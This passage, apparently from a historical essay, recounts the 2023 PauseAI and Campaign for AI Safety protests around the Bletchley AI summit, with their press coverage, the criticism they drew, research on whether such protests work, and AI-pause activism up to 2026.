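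The final list had seven cities in six countries. San Francisco, London and The Hague remained from September, and Boston, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen were new. The war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October presumably ended the plan for Jerusalem. It is unclear why the Belgian, Italian and German protests did not go ahead. PauseAI left the old press release on the same page as the final list, so a journalist relying on the release would have expected protests in Jerusalem and Berlin.

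Changes like these did little harm because the joint action needed little central organisation. PauseAI set the date and supplied the demands, a press release and a code of conduct. People in each city arranged the location, the starting time and a sign-up page or Facebook event. Anyone whose country was missing could offer on Discord to organise a protest, and in Ottawa a separate group called Align the World ran the event. If one city dropped out, the others could carry on without it. The summit gave the protests a common target, since protesters in each country could appeal to their own government's delegates. A small group in Copenhagen would hardly have been news by itself, but it could present itself as part of an international protest.

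The shared demands were directed at three groups. PauseAI told policymakers not to let companies build a superintelligence, and to apply regulations and hardware restrictions before training starts, because a new capability is hard to contain once it exists. It asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, even if competition kept them from stopping alone. It asked those invited to the summit to put safety before economic growth.

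The estimate of 30 to 40 people is for San Francisco alone. The participant who gave it also guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people walked or drove past during the two hours. Some drivers honked in support, and perhaps a quarter of the groups on foot took a flyer. The participant already knew about 80% of the protesters, all but roughly six to eight people, from the Bay Area's rationalist, effective altruism and AI alignment circles.

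No figures are known for the other six cities, so there is no worldwide total. PauseAI had predicted that the protest would be the largest ever for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin". That is very likely true of the seven cities together, since the earlier counts were all in single digits.

Elmore, who organised the San Francisco event, said that it and the Meta protest each cost around $2,000, excluding her salary. The participant thought this left out the main cost, the protesters' time, and estimated the real total at more than $10,000. Another attendee guessed that weekend working hours are worth about half as much as other working hours. The same attendee thought the protest was "kind of a fun adventure" for people who gave up social time, and would personally have paid to go.

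### Bletchley Park

On 1 November, PauseAI took its demands to the summit. It repeated the three requests of 21 October and also called for an "immediate and indefinite pause on frontier AI research and development" (PauseAI, 2023). The protesters had little hope of getting one there. Matt Clifford, who was organising the summit as the prime minister's representative, had already said that a pause would be premature and that he did not expect the summit to produce "hard controls".

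The delegates at Bletchley Park may not have seen the protesters. In *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, Rowley (2023) describes the park as behind high metal fences and roadblocks, with dozens of police officers on foot, bicycles and horses. The protesters' placards read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". One protester, Kabir Kumar, said he feared that his eight-year-old sister would not live to become an adult. Rowley does not say how many people protested.

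The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) advertised the protest in its newsletter and asked for donations, but the money was for its own advertisements in London.

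## Press coverage, criticism and evidence of effect

The press gave the 2023 protests more space than their size would suggest, but the coverage brought the Campaign for AI Safety little publicity. Politico's article on the Brussels protest and the Camden New Journal's article on the first protest at Google DeepMind both attribute the protests to PauseAI and do not mention the campaign.

In Politico, Volpicelli called the Brussels demonstration, which consisted of five people on a street corner, "puny". But he set out PauseAI's two demands, a stop to the roll-out of ever more powerful systems and a treaty signed by all governments, and noted that similar ideas had influential supporters. Elon Musk had called for a moratorium, and members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act wanted an international conference. Microsoft gave Politico a statement saying that everyone who builds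 or uses AI has an obligation to do so responsibly. The statement made no concessions, though companies of Microsoft's size rarely respond at all to protests this small.

Foot devoted much of an article in the Camden New Journal to the two protesters at DeepMind. Alistair Stewart compared AI with climate change, and Joseph Miller described a "take off" in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. DeepMind did not comment, so Foot quoted its website. The newspaper ran the article with an AI-generated picture of a Terminator-style robot editing a newspaper.

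The UCL protesters got into the news because reporters had come to see Sam Altman. The headline of Kahn's Fortune article is about Elon Musk and Mars, and a photo caption mentions both the protests and requests for selfies.

The campaign got better coverage with an opinion poll, for which it had Roy Morgan survey Australians about AI and existential risk. According to the campaign, Information Age, B&T, Startup Daily, Women's Agenda and Cryptopolitan covered the results and Sky News mentioned them. Most of these are trade or specialist outlets, but a national poll gives journalists a new figure to report, even if the group behind it is small. The campaign listed this coverage in September, so the coverage probably came too late to help Samoylov's petition, which had closed in July.

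### The "AI panic" criticism

The campaign's surveys also drew criticism from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic and became the campaign's most prominent critic. She published a two-part article called "The AI Panic Campaign", with the second part appearing on 15 October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit.

Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy* summarises her argument. She accused groups such as the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory of running surveys to find which messages best convince people that AI will cause human extinction. The groups tailored the messages by age, gender and politics. For example, "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. In her view, they were manipulating public opinion to bring a fringe idea into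 the mainstream and win severe restrictions, including surveillance and the criminalisation of AI research. She expected them to target the Bletchley summit next.

The Campaign for AI Safety replied in its late October newsletter that she had been "cherry-picking screenshots" from its website to support "a contrived narrative". It added that more people now knew about its work thanks to her, "even if ill-informed".

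The campaign did not deny testing messages. Samoylov had announced in the spring that he was testing narratives for a handbook on communicating existential risk. In a later newsletter, he told subscribers that the phrase "God-like AI" had not resonated well, especially with older people. The campaign's treaty brief also asked for criminal penalties. Weiss-Blatt therefore seems to have had the main facts right. The charge of manipulation is harder to justify, because political parties and charities routinely test their wording and Samoylov evidently believed what he was saying.

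Her account of the wider movement fits the campaign poorly. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of the year, she described a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" that effective altruism organisations had funded with half a billion dollars. She does not name the campaign, whose bank account was almost empty in June 2023. A year later, in Techdirt's *2024*, she called the movement top-down rather than grassroots because a few billionaires provided most of the money. This may be true of the large research and policy organisations, but PauseAI told Volpicelli in May 2023 that it had no sponsors.

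Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, argue that frightening rhetoric leads politicians to adopt rules that could prevent useful innovation. They note that American state legislators had introduced over 90 AI-related bills by midsummer 2023, and that the number had reached nearly 600 by April 2024. But chatbots were spreading quickly in the same months, and AI bills deal with many subjects besides extinction, so the increase is very weak evidence of the campaigners' effect.

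*How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a later letter to readers of an AI newsletter, makes the same complaint about a large message-testing study by a UK group. The letter expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organisations that look for whatever message will turn the public against AI. That objection applies less to Samoylov, who was looking for better ways to express a fear he already had.

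### The dispute over mass outreach

Some people who shared Samoylov's concerns also had doubts about the campaign. In spring 2023, a supporter reposted a Campaign for AI Safety newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum and declared that the question of whether to do mass outreach on AI safety "is over". One commenter found this "very hostile" and thought there was "a decent chance" that people would accidentally do significant harm to future efforts, because policy and advocacy are complicated. But the commenter had also spoken to Samoylov, thought some of his work was great and was especially excited about the message testing, which Weiss-Blatt later attacked.

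Another forum member answered that "analysis paralysis here could actually be lethal". This person thought a 90% chance of survival required getting a pause in place within a few months.

No pause came in those months or in the three years since. This suggests that the campaign could have taken a few more weeks to consult people, though it does not disprove an estimate of the odds. But there is no known case of the campaign damaging anyone's policy work. Weiss-Blatt described a backlash in her 2024 review, but her main American example was the governor's veto of SB-1047, a California AI safety bill backed by much larger groups than Samoylov's. The governor said he wanted workable regulation based on evidence.

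AI safety organisations have since adopted mass outreach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy donors had spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions, and that advocates are now paying popular video creators to reach the public. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, drew just over 8,000 views in total from the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. This approach is closer to Samoylov's advertising than to PauseAI's street protests, but has far more funding.

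### Sunak and the Bletchley Declaration

Samoylov made the boldest claim of success in the campaign's newsletters after Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised to look into existential risk. He wrote that the AI safety community's collective efforts were "bearing some fruit". He congratulated the AI researcher David Krueger and the Center for AI Safety, presumably for the centre's one-sentence statement of 30 May, but did not claim credit for his own group.

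Sunak's interest probably did not start with either the statement or the protests. The rejected British petition of 27 May welcomed his recognition of existential risk three days before the statement came out. On 26 May, Foot reported that Sunak had set up a taskforce and had promised "guard rails" that week. PauseAI and its allies had held only four protests by then, all probably tiny.

The open letter of March 2023 is a more likely influence. BBC News' *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* dates the surge in coverage of existential risk to that letter, published about two months before PauseAI's first protest. Sunak also met Altman in person in the week of the UCL protest. These explanations are compatible with Samoylov's, since the letter's organisers also belonged to the AI safety community, but they leave very little for street protests to explain.

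AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* traces European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's words about extinction to the May statement, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had backed. Von der Leyen also praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch thinks the companies simply saw how powerful the story was, and doubts that they planned this in secret. If this account is right, talk of extinction helped the companies avoid binding rules, the opposite of what the campaign wanted.

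The Bletchley Declaration fits either explanation. On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed to identify shared risks, support research on them, develop their own policies and meet again. They did not agree to a pause, a limit on training or any other binding rule.

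In May, PauseAI called for a summit, its first demand, and the UK government later announced one. Only five small protests had taken place by then, and there is no sign that any of them influenced the decision. Neither PauseAI nor the campaign achieved the main demand, a moratorium on frontier AI.

### Research on protest

*Go Mobilize*, a 2023 summer research project, is the fullest study of whether such protests could work. It examined whether protests could bring about a US-led pause within about five years, using Europe's protests against genetically modified (GM) crops as a precedent. The author spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and another ten on research about social movements, and surveyed six historians. The author had also taken part in several AI protests, and Stewart, who had organised two of them, commented on the text.

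European opposition to GM crops is an encouraging precedent for protesters. Europeans paid little attention to GM crops until 1996, when the crops arrived during the mad cow disease scare. The scare made people worry about food, although the disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. National governments banned crops that the EU had approved, supermarkets withdrew products, and the EU stopped approving new GM crops until 2002. *Go Mobilize* found no protests of tens of thousands of people in those years. Small groups got attention through stunts, such as dressing as superheroes and occupying the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto.

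From this, the study concludes that small AI protests can work too. It cites the UCL protest, which many outlets covered because editors already wanted stories about AI policy, and polls in which more than half of Americans supported some kind of pause. But it found hardly any politicians who clearly wanted one, whereas opponents of GM crops had allies in several governments. The author thought this lack of political support outweighed the reasons for optimism and expected a pause to be hard to achieve in the short run.

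That caution seems right, and the comparison may still be too favourable. The study examines a movement that won, so it shows that small protests can succeed but not how often they do. European countries could also ban a crop one at a time, while the campaign and PauseAI wanted a worldwide treaty.

The study's claim that the biotechnology lobby was stronger than the AI lobby is also questionable. Biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, or less than $30 million a year. Technology companies spent $70 million there in 2021, though only part of that concerned AI.

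*Go Mobilize* advised protesters to emphasise injustice, because reasoned arguments about risk do not mobilise the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, that existential-risk messages have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. The survey measured what people said about the messages, and joining a protest takes much more commitment.

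*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports ControlAI's use of the extinction argument with politicians, but argues that voters will sign petitions and write letters only if campaigners start from what already worries them. A three-person team at ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. The essay's claim about voters counts against the campaign's 2023 strategy, which was to win over voters with the extinction argument so that politicians would follow.

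PauseAI is more hopeful and argues that a mass movement for a global pause is achievable and "even probably decisive". It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its own protests are so far the main test of that claim.

### From Bletchley to 2026

PauseAI's protests spread after the summit. The group gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in February 2024 and held another international protest that May. *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reported protests in thirteen countries, up from six the previous October. In June 2025, PauseAI members staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's offices, on the street where Stewart and Miller had set up their table two years earlier. One member told Loubser (*Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*) that he had flown in from Philadelphia.

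PauseAI's access to politicians has improved more clearly, although sympathetic meetings are still far from legislation. In May 2023, a European Commission official postponed a meeting with its founder. In February 2026, its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, asked members of the European Parliament in Brussels to support a pause in the development of superintelligence. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports that, at the same meeting, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of a "trajectory towards a loss of control" and one member, Ondřej Kolář, called for regulating the pace of development. PauseAI also arranged a demonstration at the Parliament that day, with a large black box to represent AI systems that nobody understands.

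Later the same month, PauseAI joined a march in London that had about 300 people at its peak, roughly eight to ten times the estimate for San Francisco in October 2023. Its partner was Pull the Plug, a British group that wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion helped set it up in late 2025. The alliance brings in people from other movements but weakens the demand for a pause, since an assembly might not choose one.

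Open letters have attracted far more people than marches. In October 2025, 50,000 people, including leading AI scientists, signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from the AI company Anthropic got more than 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compares it with Jan Leike's nearly identical post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which got 6.1 million views, and attributes the difference to a change in public mood rather than to the argument. Years of protest may have contributed to that change, but AI also became far more capable over the same period.

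In its last known newsletter, from late October 2023, the Campaign for AI Safety said it was updating its main policy document. It is unclear whether the group is still active.
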